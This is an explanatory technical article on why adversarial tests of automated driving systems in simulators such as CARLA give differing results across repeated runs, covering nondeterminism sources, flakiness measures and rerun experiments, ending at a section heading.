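# Reproducibility of adversarial test failures in driving simulators: repeated runs and how to report them

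## What it means for a simulated driving failure to recur

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software that turns a vehicle's sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Developers do much of their testing in driving simulators, because staging a near-collision on a real road is expensive and can hurt someone. Some of these tests are adversarial, meaning the tester chooses the scene, its objects or the behaviour of other road users to make the ADS fail. For *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for example, researchers dressed virtual pedestrians in shirts printed with a pattern meant to defeat the car's object detector. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine.

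The same scene, run again with unchanged settings, may end differently. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows two CARLA runs that start from the same scene. The car avoids the bicycle ahead of it in one run and hits it in the other. A single simulated collision is therefore weak evidence about the software. Measuring how often a failure recurs first requires defining what counts as the same failure.

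### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary test, a car drives down a city street at 40 km/h, a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from between parked cars, and the car's object detector misses her.

The *scenario* is the full description of this test: the map, the weather, the route, and the other road users and their planned behaviour, including where the pedestrian starts and when she sets off. The *ego vehicle* is the car that the ADS drives. A *run* is one execution of the scenario from start to end.

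Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin explain in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that a run advances in small time steps, for example of 0.05 seconds. At each step the simulator produces sensor data, such as the image that a camera on the ego vehicle would take. The ADS reads the data and returns a driving command. The simulator applies the command, moves the car, the pedestrian and everyone else forward by one step, and renders the next image from the car's new position. This is called *closed-loop simulation* because what the ADS does changes what its sensors receive next. In an open-loop test the ADS receives data from a recorded drive, which stays the same whether or not the software would have braked. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), also distinguish between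 the two kinds of test.

Many systems divide the work between sensing and commanding among modules. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, describe the usual four. Perception outputs a bounding box around each object it finds. Prediction extends each box into a likely path over the next moments. Planning chooses a series of points for the ego vehicle to pass through, clear of those paths, and control converts the points into steering, throttle and brake values. If perception outputs no box for the pedestrian, the later modules have nothing to react to, and the planned path may run straight through her. (An end-to-end system uses a single neural network from sensor data to command, so there may be no box to inspect.)

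The log of a run is its *trace*. Osikowicz and colleagues write it as τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ), where oᵢ is the ADS's observation at step i and aᵢ is its command. Ten seconds of driving at 0.05 seconds per step produces 200 pairs. The run stops when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or the time limit expires, and then an *oracle*, a rule or program, classifies the run as passed or failed. Wang and colleagues' collision oracle computes the smallest distance between the ego vehicle's bounding box and any other object's box over the whole run, and the run fails if that distance is zero.

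### Error, outcome and cause

When a simulated car hits a pedestrian and the tester runs the scenario again, the second run might repeat the detector's error in a given frame (no box around the pedestrian in frame 112), the driving outcome (a collision), or the cause of that outcome (the car hit her *because* the detector missed her). It can repeat some of these but not others.

Errors in single frames often have no effect on the outcome of a drive. A detector that misses the pedestrian in frame 112 and finds her in frame 113 has delayed the car by a twentieth of a second. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that re-planning can compensate for such errors in closed-loop testing, whereas the standard scores for detectors treat every error alike. Wang and colleagues measured how much error a system could tolerate. They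 took 100 CARLA scenarios in which the ADS had driven normally and randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes that perception produced. With distortions of up to 10%, an average of 3% of the scenarios ended in failure; with distortions of up to 50%, 19% did, though the three repetitions varied widely, at 29%, 9% and 18%. Because the researchers distorted boxes without deleting any, their figures are a poor guide to what happens when perception misses a pedestrian altogether.

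*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway scenarios in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Nearly three quarters of the runs had the same kind of error but no crash.

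The number of frames in which a detector misses a person is a poor measure of how many collisions will follow, because it also matters which frames those are. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings of simulated versions of the emergency braking tests used by Euro NCAP, the European vehicle safety programme. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles, the car's detector found the pedestrian in only 13.97% of frames, but early enough to avoid a collision in 65.63% of cases. When a cyclist rode in plain view ahead of the car, the detector found the cyclist in 89.20% of frames, and every collision was avoidable. The researchers calculated these outcomes from the recordings, assuming that the car would brake hard once the detector had found the person in three consecutive frames. No ADS was driving, so the results show which collisions could have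 been avoided, not what a given system would have done.

A driving system can also fail without any large error by the network. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), closed-loop tests exposed many safety violations that frame-by-frame tests had missed, because small errors added up over time. Every large error in that study led to a severe violation, which is hard to reconcile with the tolerance that Wang and colleagues measured. The difference is likely because the 2019 study tested neural networks that set the steering directly, with no separate planner to compensate for a mistake. Researchers usually call tests of the network alone *model-level* and those of the whole driving system *system-level*, and neither can replace the other.

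The cause is the hardest of the three to pin down. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in one run, and in the next it finds her but the prediction module predicts that she will stop at the kerb. The log records "collision with pedestrian" both times. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes three causes: detection or tracking missed the object, the forecast of its movement was wrong, or the planner failed although detection, tracking and forecasting had worked. The cause determines what an adversarial test is evidence for. If the claim is that a printed shirt hides people from the detector, a second collision caused by a bad forecast does not support it.

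Wang and colleagues attribute a collision to a module only if that module's error exceeded a tolerance shortly before the collision and no other module's did. They applied this rule to collisions that two earlier test generators, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, had each found in six hours. No single module met this rule in 47 of AVFuzzer's 98 collisions and 190 of BehAVExplor's 265, typically because several modules had erred. Perception alone was to blame in nine of the AVFuzzer collisions and six of the BehAVExplor collisions. Even when a crash follows a missed pedestrian, the miss may not have caused it.

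A failure should count as recurring even if the traces differ between runs. The traces diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues reran, yet 124 of the scenarios produced the same violations in each of ten runs. A car that runs the red light every time has failed in the same way, even if its path varies slightly. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) study lifts and robots, and count a failure as reproduced when the new runs show the same class of failure with the same statistical characteristics. They add that the root cause may be a sequence of events rather than one defect. Their standard also suits driving, provided the tester says how finely the classes are divided. Osikowicz and colleagues count violations of each rule, so they treat one collision and two collisions as different results, while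 a pass/fail oracle would record both as failures.

### Nondeterminism and two kinds of repetition

*Nondeterminism* means different behaviour from identical inputs and settings. Some of it is *intentional*. Osikowicz and colleagues give the examples of a virtual lidar (a laser range sensor) that occasionally drops weak measurement points, and of background drivers who choose their actions from a probability distribution. In the running example, the scenario's designer might let the pedestrian hesitate at the kerb for anything up to a second. A program makes such choices from a pseudo-random sequence, and one number, the *random seed*, fixes the sequence. The same seed gives the same hesitation. The EU regulation of 2022 asks for this kind of control: manufacturers must characterise the variance of their stochastic models and must be able to re-execute them deterministically. (The European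 Commission amended the regulation and adapted several of its definitions in March 2026.)

*Unintentional* nondeterminism is variation that nobody designed in, such as the effects of parallel computations finishing in a different order each time. Fixing the seed does not remove it. Osikowicz and colleagues use the term "simulation nondeterminism" only when the ADS itself is deterministic. But an ADS can vary too, and a changed result alone is not enough to tell whether the simulator or the ADS varied.

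A *flaky scenario* is one for which the oracle's result changes between runs with the same set-up. Software engineers have long used "flaky" for tests that both pass and fail on the same code. A simulator can be nondeterministic without a given scenario being flaky. For example, the car might stop two metres from the pedestrian in one run and three metres in the next, and pass both times.

Testers can rerun a scenario in two ways. An *identical repetition* keeps every controllable setting unchanged, including the seed. A *varied repetition* makes a small deliberate change, such as using a new seed or starting the pedestrian 20 cm further to the left. Testers use identical repetitions to estimate how often this exact test fails, and varied repetitions to check whether the failure also occurs in slightly different arrangements of the same situation. In a perfectly deterministic set-up, identical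 repetitions all give the same result, so only varied repetitions can add information.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a given scenario fails in one run. Testers estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the number of valid runs. A run is valid if the scenario took place as described. If the simulator crashed, or a pedestrian in the scenario never appeared, the run counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

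### Soft and hard flakiness

Many oracles compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Amini and colleagues use this to define two measures. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the scores from n runs of the same test, where low scores mean danger.

- *Soft flakiness* is the spread of the scores: max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).
- *Hard flakiness* is a yes or a no. It is present if at least one score lies above the threshold (a pass) and at least one lies at or below it (a failure).

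Suppose five identical repetitions of the pedestrian test give minimum distances between car and pedestrian of 1.4, 0.6, 0.0, 2.1 and 0.9 metres. Soft flakiness is 2.1 − 0.0 = 2.1 metres. With a threshold of zero, the third run fails and the other four pass, so the scenario is hard flaky, with an estimated failure rate of 20%. If the tester instead counts any approach to within one metre as a failure, the second, third and fifth runs fail, and the estimate for the same five runs rises to 60%.

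Hard flakiness implies soft flakiness, since a score above the threshold cannot equal a score at or below it. The converse does not hold, because without the third run the remaining scores still span 1.5 metres, yet every run passes at a threshold of zero.

Hard and soft flakiness are both coarse measures. Under hard flakiness, a scenario that fails once in five runs gets the same label as one that fails four times in five. A tester who had stopped after two runs (1.4 and 0.6 metres) would have found no hard flakiness. Soft flakiness depends only on the two most extreme runs and can never shrink as runs are added, so values from five runs and fifty runs are not comparable. It also depends on the choice of score. If the score is distance, which cannot fall below zero, five collisions at very different speeds would have a soft flakiness of zero.

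### Precision and accuracy

Repeated simulator runs can agree with one another without matching the real world. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) use three engineering terms in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. *Precision* is how closely repeated runs agree with one another. *Accuracy* is how close their average is to a reference value, which for a driving simulator may come from the real world. *Tolerance* is how much spread the tester will accept. Chance and colleagues set it at 1 cm for the positions of cars and pedestrians in a town.

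A deterministic simulator has perfect precision by construction but may still be inaccurate. For example, it might render the pedestrian's dark coat as a flat black patch, causing the detector to miss her in ten runs out of ten. On a real street, where the coat has folds and catches the light, the same detector would find her. Conversely, a simulator whose results vary widely between runs may be accurate on average. Intentional nondeterminism can even improve accuracy while reducing precision, because real pedestrians do not all hesitate for the same length of time. Rerunning a scenario in one simulator therefore measures only precision, and measuring accuracy requires a comparison with something outside that simulator.

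### The word "reproducibility"

Researchers use "reproducibility" both for rerunning their test and for having someone else confirm a finding. Osikowicz and colleagues mostly mean reruns. Until 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose definitions many computer scientists follow, used "reproducibility" for a different team with a different set-up and "replicability" for a different team with the same set-up. It then swapped the two terms, as *Identifying Quality Mersenne Twister Streams For Parallel Stochastic Simulations* (2024) recounts. The international vocabulary of metrology, which *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reprints, defines reproducibility as a form of measurement precision. Readers who see the word in a paper on driving tests therefore need to check what the researchers did.

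*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) makes the more useful distinction, between disagreement within one simulator and disagreement across simulators. *Replication* is the plainest name for the wider check of testing the same finding in another simulator, on a real vehicle or by another team. "Reproducibility" can then loosely name the whole subject. The table compares these terms with the ACM's current ones, as listed in *KheOps* (2023).

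| What happens | Term | ACM term since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The same team reruns the scenario and changes nothing | Identical repetition | Repeatability |
| The same team reruns it with a small deliberate change | Varied repetition | None |
| The same team tests the finding in another simulator or on a real vehicle | Replication | None |
| Another team reruns the test with the original team's files | Replication | Reproducibility |
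| Another team rebuilds the test with its own tools | Replication | Replicability |

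## Why the same scenario can end differently

A program that performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result. A simulated drive involves several programs running at once: the simulator's physics and graphics, the script that moves the traffic, and the ADS. Their relative timing depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, so the order of operations, and therefore the result, can differ between runs of the same scenario.

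### Time steps and real time

CARLA runs on a game engine. As Chance and colleagues describe it, such an engine repeatedly reads its inputs, calculates how everything moves during a short time step and draws the result. A game has to keep up with its player on both fast and slow computers, so many engines use a *variable* time step, which equals the time the computer needed for the previous frame. If another program briefly slows the computer down, the next step covers more simulated time.

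The length of the time step affects the simulated physics. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 40 km/h at 8 m/s², and a simple physics program calculates the distance covered in each step by multiplying the speed at the start of the step by the step's length. The car stops after 8.0 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds and after 8.3 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds, while the exact distance is 7.7 metres. A pedestrian standing 8.1 metres ahead is hit only in the run with the longer steps. Real physics engines use more accurate methods. According to the documentation page *Synchrony and time-step*, CARLA by default divides each step into as many as ten physics substeps of at most 0.01 seconds. This reduces the error, but with a variable step the error still differs between runs.

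CARLA also has a server, which runs the simulation, and clients, through which the ADS receives images and sends commands. By default the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the clients. Suppose the detector takes 80 milliseconds to process an image in one run and 120 milliseconds in the next. If the simulation runs in real time, a car at 40 km/h travels 44 cm further in the second run before the command arrives.

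The outcome can also depend on the machine's speed if the test script times events by the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Osikowicz and colleagues point out that one machine may need ten seconds to simulate one second of driving, and another only two. A script that releases the pedestrian after three seconds on the computer's clock therefore releases her after 0.3 simulated seconds on the slow machine and 1.5 on the fast one.

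*BehAVExplor* (2023), a paper on a test generator, reports delays of this kind with Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS, in the simulator LGSVL. LGSVL rendered lidar data slowly, so the data reached Apollo's perception module late and the ADS made wrong decisions. The test generator therefore bypassed perception and sent Apollo the true positions of all objects. Apollo's modules also slowed down after long continuous operation and caused false failures, so the test generator restarted them periodically and replayed each failed scenario. Restarts and replays would also suit an adversarial perception test, but bypassing perception would remove the component being tested.

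### Threads and rounding

A game engine divides its work among *threads*, sequences of instructions that can run at the same time on different processor cores. The operating system's scheduler decides when each thread runs, and if two threads have equal priority, either may go first. If one thread updates the pedestrian's position while another checks for collisions, the check uses her new position if the update finishes first and her old one otherwise. Chance and colleagues add that how long a core takes to fetch data depends on where the data is in memory, which can also change the order in which threads finish.

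Pathfinding can also make runs differ. CARLA's pedestrians choose their routes with A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising path. When two paths look equally promising, the program may choose between them based on how it stored them. Chance and colleagues judged from the engine's documentation and code that CARLA's version should repeat exactly as long as the program builds its list of candidates in the same way. A change elsewhere in the software could alter the list and send the pedestrian along a different route.

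Rounding, which many accounts blame for differing results, can change a result between runs when the order of operations changes. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each sum gives the same answer every time it is run. Chance and colleagues therefore argue that rounding errors are repeatable, provided the program, hardware, configuration and order of operations all stay the same. Osikowicz and colleagues and Valle and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the causes of varying simulations. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the sums differ only when the order changes and the computer rounds.

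The order of addition also affects neural networks, because they add up thousands of products on a graphics processor (GPU). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes GPU programs in which each core adds its partial sum to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on the GPU's scheduler and can change between runs. In the paper's experiments, these *atomic* additions were the only true source of nondeterminism, and they occurred in just a few specialised programs. Many such operations have deterministic replacements. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines how these replacements affect speed and how reliable their documentation is in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

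Repeated runs on one GPU usually agree, but changing the GPU is riskier because different designs may add the same numbers in different orders, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. Both this paper and the one on bit-exact inference deal with language models, but driving networks use the same kind of arithmetic. If a tester splits ten runs between two GPU models, the runs are no longer identical repetitions.

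Images can vary between runs even if the physics does not. According to *Reproducibility and Determinism* in the documentation for Isaac Lab, a robot simulation framework, physics-only runs need no special setting to be reproducible, but realistic rendering needs an extra option. A test of a camera-based detector therefore needs to check the images as well as the vehicles' positions.

### Starting conditions

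Small differences between runs can arise before the first step, while the simulator loads the map, places the vehicles and pedestrians and starts the traffic lights. In CARLA, a script that turns on synchronous mode only after the world has loaded may begin with different timestamps in each run, which slightly changes the physics and the timing of the traffic lights. An overloaded server can also lose individual commands. CARLA's documentation recommends sending commands in batches, because the server then either executes each command or reports that it failed.

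A lost command may go unnoticed. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene. A scenario that asks for 50 background cars might start with 50 in one run and 49 in the next, with identical configuration files. Counting the road users at the first step would reveal the difference with little effort.

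CARLA's developers have fixed some faults of this kind. According to the simulator's changelog, version 0.9.13 changed how map sections load, specifically to increase determinism. An earlier entry lists a fix for varying output from sensors that trace rays. Results from an older version may therefore include faults that a newer one lacks, so one set of repetitions should not mix versions.

### Messages between modules

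The modules of an ADS often run as separate programs and exchange messages. Many use ROS 2, a widely used set of communication software for robots. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example of four modules in a diamond, where A sends data to B and C, and both send their results to D. In a car, B might find objects in camera images, C might find them in lidar data, and D might combine the two. Which result reaches D first depends on how long B and C take and on network delays. Each module may also have its own timer, and the offset between two timers depends on how quickly each module started.

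Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2022), in *Xronos*, found a dangerous message-ordering problem in Autoware.Auto, an open-source ADS. One module reported the car's gear on one channel and its speed on another. ROS 2 keeps messages in order within a channel but not across channels. When the car changed from driving forwards to reversing, the planner could therefore receive a negative speed while it still had "drive" stored as the gear. The researchers repeated the message sequence 300,000 times at each of several speeds. At ordinary message rates, a test for this error would pass 99.8% of the time, so ten repetitions would usually miss it. When they sent messages less than a millisecond apart, errors became about a hundred times as common.

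Teper and colleagues ran a synthetic benchmark 20 times for 60 seconds each. The benchmark imitates Autoware's 24 modules without doing real perception. Under ordinary ROS 2, their measure of how much the order of two operations drifts between runs reached 100% for some pairs. It fell to zero when they ran the same code under Lingua Franca, a language that orders events by a logical clock instead of by arrival time. One limit of the method is that it cannot convert systems in which several modules publish on the same channel.

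Unlike most of the other causes, variation in message timing comes from the ADS itself and would also occur on a real car. Removing this variation only in the simulator would make the tests more repeatable but could hide a fault.

### Sampling and faulty oracles

Some newer driving models are random by design. A diffusion model, for example, gradually turns random noise into a planned path, so the same camera image can lead to different paths. Valle and colleagues describe this effect in a robot arm whose model converts random noise into movements. Given identical instructions and starting positions, the robot may act differently, and each action changes what its camera sees next. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports average scores over nine evaluations of each trained model in CARLA because the evaluations are stochastic.

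Fixing the random seed helps but does not always make two runs identical. If the model processes one extra frame in the second run, it draws extra random numbers, and every later decision uses different numbers than it did in the first run.

Average scores can hide the effects of sampling. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), changing the sampling seed moved the mean score by at most 0.06 to 0.18 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Larger changes in individual scenes may have cancelled out, and an early difference has little chance to grow when the drives are recorded. Closed-loop results for individual routes vary more. *Commit2Drive* (2026) includes two CARLA runs of MindDrive, a released driving model, in which 149 of 219 routes received the same score both times and 27 changed between success and failure. The paper uses several random seeds for its results, so these changes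 may come partly from sampling and partly from the simulator.

Errors in the oracle can also change the recorded result. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known problem in its collision detection, which Osikowicz and colleagues think may explain why collisions between vehicles were among their least repeatable results. If they are right, two runs could contain the same contact and produce different collision counts. A tester can check this by using the logged positions to calculate the distance between the vehicles' bounding boxes and comparing it with the oracle's output.

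### What CARLA's settings fix

Several CARLA settings address these problems. In *synchronous mode*, the server waits for a signal from the client before each step, so a slow ADS no longer misses part of the drive. A *fixed time step* makes every step cover the same amount of simulated time. CARLA's Traffic Manager module drives the background cars, which have no destination and choose a direction at random at each junction. The *traffic seed* fixes all of the module's random numbers, according to CARLA's *Traffic Manager* documentation.

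| Setting | What it fixes | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous mode | The server running ahead of the ADS | The order of threads within a step; message order inside the ADS |
| Fixed time step | Steps that vary with the computer's speed | The order of calculations within a step |
| Traffic seed | The random choices of background cars | Random numbers in the test script or the ADS; the physics |
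| Reloading the world before each run | Objects and traffic-light states left over from the previous run | Anything that varies during loading |

The Traffic Manager's seed works reliably only when both the Traffic Manager and the simulator are in synchronous mode. If several clients are connected, only one should send the signal for the next step, because the server treats every signal as a request to advance.

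CARLA's developers introduced the deterministic traffic mode in version 0.9.11. In the same version, they replaced the game engine's partly random animation of struck pedestrians with their own. The new animation is more repeatable but, according to the release notes, looks less realistic.

Later evidence does not support the documentation's broad promise that a user who follows all the steps will get the same outcome in every run. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes five runs of one CARLA scenario with a fixed traffic seed, two of them started with exactly the same command. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged and produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. This is fairly good news for a tester who only wants to know whether the car crashed, but a tester who compares total scores would see a large difference that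 came entirely from what happened after the crash.

### How far CARLA's vehicles drifted in 2021

The study by Chance and colleagues predates many current versions of these tools. They used CARLA 0.9.6, which did not yet have the deterministic traffic mode, but they ran it in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a T-junction, with no ADS involved. The researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times and used other programs to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. They recorded each road user's position every 0.1 seconds and calculated the standard deviation of that position across the runs. The table gives the largest value for any road user at any moment.

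| Road users | Collision | All conditions | Load of 75% or less, before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | None | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars | Car and car | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | None | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 59 cm | Far below 0.01 cm |
| Two pedestrians | With or without | Far below 0.01 cm | Far below 0.01 cm |

CARLA met the researchers' 1 cm tolerance in every test only when the load was at most 75% and they excluded everything after a collision. In the test with the largest deviation, a car not involved in the collision began to drift about five seconds after it. A crash between two background cars could therefore disturb an ego vehicle far away.

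Scheduling explains part of the effect of load. Giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs considerably reduced the variation at 75% load, though it was still higher than on an idle computer. Tying the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement. In earlier trials, the researchers also tried several game engine settings meant to improve determinism, but none made a significant difference.

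The researchers' 1 cm tolerance for standard deviation can miss rare, larger deviations. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. The researchers rightly concluded that 100 runs might have missed the problem. But if three runs in 1,000 are off by 10 cm and the rest agree perfectly, the standard deviation is only 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. A tester who cares about rare deviations should also check the largest difference between any single run and the average.

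Chance and colleagues turned their experience into a method with five stages:

1. Design tests that vary one suspected cause at a time. Give the road users fixed routes, some with collisions and some without, and choose a tolerance.
2. Fix the simulator's settings, including the time step, synchronous mode, random seeds and software versions.
3. Control the computer: test its memory, close unnecessary programs and set the load deliberately.
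4. Run the tests, increasing the number of repetitions tenfold at a time until the largest deviation is unlikely to exceed the tolerance. Log positions and load.
5. Find out which conditions push the deviation over the tolerance, and avoid them.

The right tolerance depends on the question being tested. The researchers rejected 1 metre because it could not separate a collision from a near miss, and a trillionth of a metre because harmless rounding errors would exceed it. Their choice of 1 cm is reasonable if the car normally passes the pedestrian at half a metre, but too loose if the attack leaves a gap of a few millimetres. They also recommend testing an ego vehicle's controller separately, since it may add its own variation.

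### Where the traces first diverge

Osikowicz and colleagues tested driving systems in two simulators, both running at 20 steps per second. In CARLA 0.9.15, they tested TransFuser++, an end-to-end system that uses a front camera, lidar and a speedometer, on the 220 scenarios of the Bench2Drive benchmark. Each scenario is a route of about 150 metres with one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they generated 1,500 scenarios in which a small neural network drove using lidar data. Because the driving systems and scenarios differed, the researchers do not use the results to rank the simulators.

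Two runs of each scenario were compared to find the first element that differed between their traces. The runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 of these they did so within the first three observations, or about a tenth of a second of driving. In MetaDrive, the runs diverged in only 71 of the 1,500 scenarios, 58 of them at the first or second observation.

The paper defines odd positions in a trace as observations and even positions as commands, although its rule for reading the positions reverses the two. If repeated runs first differ at an observation, the simulator varied. If they first differ at a command, the ADS reacted differently to the same observations, which happened in nine MetaDrive scenarios. In CARLA, the three late divergences came at positions 18 (a command), 19 and 23 (both observations).

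The researchers conclude that the start-up of the scenario is the most common cause. The timing is consistent with this but does not identify the mechanism, because threads finishing in a different order during the first physics step would produce the same timing. The figures also do not rule out TransFuser++ as a source of variation, because different observations can be expected to produce different commands whether or not the ADS itself varies. A tester could isolate variation in the ADS by recording the observations from one run, feeding them to the ADS several times and comparing the commands.

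The paper's other result sounds more dramatic: after 12 seconds, the average similarity between two CARLA traces had fallen below 10%. In MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after 120 seconds. The measure works as follows. Each observation or command is a list of numbers, or vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers rescale this to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the values for all elements so far:

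S(τ₁, τ₂) = ∏ₖ (cos(e₁ₖ, e₂ₖ) + 1) / 2

Here e₁ₖ and e₂ₖ are the k-th elements of the two traces. A 12-second trace at 20 steps per second has 480 elements, because each step contains an observation and a command. If every pair of elements has a similarity of 0.995, the product is 0.995⁴⁸⁰, or about 9%, so two drives can get a low score even when they are almost the same at every step.

The product can never rise, so two cars that briefly separate and then drive identically keep their low score. A single step in which one car only brakes and the other only accelerates halves the score, and four such steps reduce it to about 6%. The paper's finding that variation accumulates over time therefore follows partly from the formula. The measure can also miss real differences because the cosine ignores a vector's length. Commands of 20% and 80% throttle, both without braking or steering, count as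 identical. The result does establish that the CARLA runs were not exact copies, but determining how far apart the cars were requires measurements in metres, like those of Chance and colleagues.

### How small differences change the outcome

Most small differences have no effect on whether a test passes, but the exceptions tend to involve a threshold. In one of the least repeatable CARLA scenarios, a car in the next lane cuts in front of the ego vehicle. In one replay, the other car pulled ahead before changing lanes, and the crash was severe enough to stop the ego vehicle. In another, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the collision was mild enough for the ego vehicle to drive on. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that slight early deviations in the other car's path led to the different outcomes.

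Perception has thresholds too. Suppose an ADS brakes for a pedestrian only if its detector finds her in at least three out of five frames. If the detector finds her in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent of one another, the probability of braking is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Probability of detection per frame | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
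| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The rule makes a good detector more reliable and a poor one less so. Near a detection rate of 0.5, each percentage point change in the rate changes the probability of braking by almost two points, compared with only a quarter of a point near 0.9. An adversarial pattern that lowers the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore moves the test to where small changes in detection affect braking most. Results should vary most between runs when an attack only partly works.

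The images differ slightly between runs, perhaps because the pedestrian stands a few millimetres further to the left, and this can move the detector's confidence across its threshold. The randomness therefore need not come from the detector, which usually gives the same output for the same image.

However, the frames are not fully independent. At 20 frames per second, a car at 40 km/h moves 56 cm between frames and a walking pedestrian about 7 cm. Her coat, pose and lighting look nearly the same from one frame to the next, so if the detector misses her once, it will probably miss her again. In the extreme case, the detector gives the same result in all five frames, and the probability of braking equals the probability of detection in a single frame. With a detection rate of 0.9, the chance that the car fails to brake is then 10%, compared with just under 1% for independent frames. A tester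 who multiplies single-frame probabilities could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten.

Detection also changes as the car approaches, and the timing of a gap in detection matters. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a case in which Apollo detected a pedestrian and accounted for them in its plan, then lost them for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. A gap of the same length might have done no harm if it had fallen between two planning cycles, and where it falls can depend on message timing inside the ADS.

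## Controlled experiments that rerun the same scenario

Researchers measure how often small timing differences change a result by fixing every setting they can, running each scenario several times and comparing what the oracle records. Teams in Sheffield and Ottawa have done this with thousands of runs. Between 0% and 74% of scenarios gave different results within ten runs, depending on the set-up and the rule tested.

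### Violation counts in CARLA and MetaDrive

Osikowicz and colleagues at Sheffield ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times in CARLA 0.9.15, with TransFuser++ driving. After every run they counted the violations of each safety rule, such as hitting a pedestrian, hitting a vehicle, running a red light or driving much slower than the surrounding traffic. They treated two runs as showing the same behaviour if all the counts matched. For example, a car that ran no red lights in three runs, one in four and two in the other three showed three behaviours. The car showed more than one behaviour in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and at least three in 46 of those.

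In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 randomly generated scenarios were flaky. In one, the car sometimes stayed in the middle lane at the end of its route and finished without a violation, but in other runs it moved to the right-hand lane and hit the pavement several times. The low rate is of limited use to someone testing perception, because the scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and the driver used lidar distances instead of camera images.

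The 43.6% is an upper limit on the share of CARLA scenarios that switched between pass and fail, because every switch changes a count but other differences between runs can also change it. The three-lane motorway cut-in described earlier produced six behaviours in ten runs, but both illustrated replays contain a collision, so a plain collision oracle would have recorded both as failures.

To see which rules varied, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each violation count over the ten runs. Driving too slowly varied most, with an average of 0.47 across the 96 flaky scenarios, followed by collisions with vehicles at 0.32. For scale, a scenario with one collision in one run and none in the other nine has a standard deviation of 0.32. (The published values fit a formula that divides by nine, although the paper prints one that divides by ten. A route can time out only once per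 run, so dividing by ten could never give the reported maximum of 0.53.)

All other rules averaged below 0.1, and Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that testers can check them in CARLA without much concern about flakiness. That conclusion is too strong for a perception test. For collisions with pedestrians, the average was 0.01 and the maximum 0.63, so the count varied in at most three of the 96 scenarios. But each scenario stages a single hazard, often something other than a pedestrian, and the count also stays constant if the car never comes close to hitting anyone. An attack that hides a pedestrian from the detector in about half the frames would create a borderline case, and this benchmark may contain hardly any cases like it.

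### The earlier figure of 31.3%

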